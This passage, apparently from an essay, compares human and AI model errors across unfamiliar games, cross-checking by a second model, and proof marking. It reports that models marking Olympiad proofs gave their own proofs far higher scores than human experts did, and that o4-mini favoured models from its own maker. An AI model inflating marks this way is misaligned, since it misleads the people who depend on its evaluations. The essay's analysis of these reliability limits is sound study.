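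People and models may be most alike in citing real works that don't support their claims, because both can cite a work without having read it properly. To compare how often each does this, someone would have to open every cited source and apply the same standard to people and models.

### Recovering in an unfamiliar game

People and models look much more alike when the result of an action shows them that they were wrong. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions, in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. It uses recordings of people thinking aloud as they played and published records of models playing the same 25 games inside harnesses. In one game, a participant planned to put an orange object in place and then move a yellow one. Moving the yellow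 object also moved the orange one, so the participant had to work out how the two were linked.

| | People, 144 completed games | Models with harnesses, 119 completed games |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts at a goal, later recovered | 916 of 1,002 (91%) | 728 of 822 (89%) |
| False conclusions about a rule, later corrected | 11 of 15 (73%) | 451 of 593 (76%) |
| Slips in carrying out a move, later corrected | 134 of 136 (99%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
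| Times a player said they did not understand a rule and offered no explanation | 79 | 29 |

Both groups failed about seven times per game and recovered from around nine in ten of them. A game shows immediately when a plan has not worked, and models are much worse at fixing an answer when the only feedback is "Are you sure?"

The recovery rates overstate how often players in general recover, because both groups include only completed games and a player who never recovers is unlikely to finish. The overstatement is probably larger for people. The five combinations of model and harness apparently played 125 games, of which 119 are included, so very few are missing. But a person who gave up or ran out of time on a game was sent home without playing the rest, and that game does not appear in the data. The models' results are also partly due to their harnesses, which stored past observations and,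 in some cases, tested a proposed rule against earlier moves.

The groups differed more in the errors they made. People made a mistake carrying out a move almost once per game, for example by clicking just outside a button, while the models hardly ever did. The models recorded 593 false conclusions, and the people recorded 15. Liu and colleagues warn that this gap is partly due to how beliefs were recorded, since the models wrote theirs down as explicit claims and people did not voice every belief they held.

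People also acted without a theory more often. Of the actions they took to get information, 41% explored something unfamiliar without any hypothesis, compared with 11% for the models. When the goal of a level was unclear, the models had at least one guess about it in 79 of 83 cases, and people in 36 of 57. People were similarly more willing to leave a question open in the Olympiad and the word puzzles. Guessing did the models little harm in the games, because the next move could prove a bad guess wrong.

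### Errors that models share

Users often check one model's answer by asking another. How well this works depends on the models' error consistency, measured by kappa. Suppose both are right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the second model disagrees with 90% of the first one's errors, and when the two agree, they are wrong 1.2% of the time. If kappa is 0.5, the second model disagrees with 45% of the first one's errors, and when the two agree, they are wrong 6% of the time.

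A weaker checker can then be more useful than a stronger one. A person who is right on only 80% of the questions, but whose errors are unrelated to the model's, would disagree with 80% of the model's errors. The person would also raise more false alarms, wrongly disputing 18% of all the answers, compared with 4.5% for the second model.

In the study by LeGris and colleagues, the hard puzzles overlapped more between models than between models and people, which supports the higher kappa. Famous failures suggest the same. Most models in Opper's first car-wash trial gave the same wrong advice, so a user who asked a second model would probably have got it again. In the test by Petrov and colleagues, the third Olympiad problem was to determine whether Alice or Bob can always win a game. Most models argued for Bob, but the correct answer is Alice. Individual models also tended to repeat a failed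 strategy in all four attempts, so asking one of them again would not have helped much either.

Marking a proof should be easier than writing one, especially with a correct solution for comparison. Petrov and colleagues gave three models a correct solution and a marking scheme and asked them to mark the Olympiad proofs. The table shows the score out of 42 that each model gave its own proofs.

| Marker | Score from human experts | Score from the model itself |
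|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 18.4 |

The last two gave generous marks to nearly every model, so this isn't simply favouritism. Overall, o4-mini's marks were closest to the human experts', but it was more lenient with models from its own maker. Judging by the published averages, it overrated the four OpenAI models by about 8.5 points and the other seven by about 2.8. A shared style or shared blind spots could explain the difference, but we can't tell which from the study. These models date from early 2025, and later ones may mark better, but users can't easily tell without some human marking for comparison.

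Models share some errors but not others. Two models are unlikely to invent the same title, so comparing their answers worked as a filter in Naser's test of references. But every model tends to give the same familiar answer to a trick question. Asking a second model is therefore a reasonable way to screen a reading list, but it is a poor way to find out whether the first one misread a question.

### Does the pattern show a lack of understanding?

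The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and others read this pattern of failures as a sign that models lack human-like understanding. On this view, someone who really understood what a car wash is for, or what a sister is, could not solve the hard parts of such a problem and miss the easy one. Li and colleagues start from a similar position, arguing that failures on simple variants of hard tasks suggest mechanisms "fundamentally different from human reasoning".

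This reading predicts that fixing one error will not fix similar ones. A model trained on one version of a puzzle should still fail on the next, and it should still define concepts that it can't apply, as in the studies of potemkin understanding. How hard a task is for people should also remain a poor guide to whether models fail at it, even as models' scores rise.

Others blame uneven training. If models fail where they have had little practice, varied practice should close the gap, including on versions of the task they weren't trained on. The pattern of failures should also change whenever developers change what they train for. Some of the evidence on how models check their work fits this explanation well. People kept closer track of their goals and limits on open-ended problems than on well-defined ones, while models did the opposite. Li and colleagues link the models' behaviour to training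 on problems with checkable answers, which would teach a model to check its work only where it can recompute the result.

In one experiment, telling models how to organise their thinking, for instance by setting out the conflicting positions in a dilemma before trying to resolve it, raised the accuracy of the five strongest models on open-ended problems by 9.7 percentage points. Those models evidently had abilities they were not using. The five weakest gained almost nothing on the same problems, so the instructions could not give them abilities they lacked.

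Another reply is that people have odd blind spots too. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people often fail to apply an abstract if-then rule, but succeed when a logically equivalent rule is about a familiar social situation. Few would conclude from this that people don't understand the word "if", yet a model that solves one version of the Alice puzzle and fails another is behaving similarly. If limited effort explains both, people and models should make similar mistakes under similar limits, and more effort should reduce them. LeGris and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that people and models both *satisfice*, meaning that they accept the first rule that fits well enough.

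No reading fully accounts for the evidence. Human limits alone don't easily explain why models fail on such different puzzles from people, and wholly alien reasoning doesn't easily explain why the better models' errors are so hard to tell from human ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the two Alice puzzles fit both of the other readings, because training on a single puzzle is also very uneven training.

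Human blind spots are easier to plan around than a model's, even if the two have similar causes. People still make the errors Wason found in the 1960s, so a teacher or an employer can anticipate them. A model's blind spots can change with the next release, as GPT-5's did on the car-wash question.
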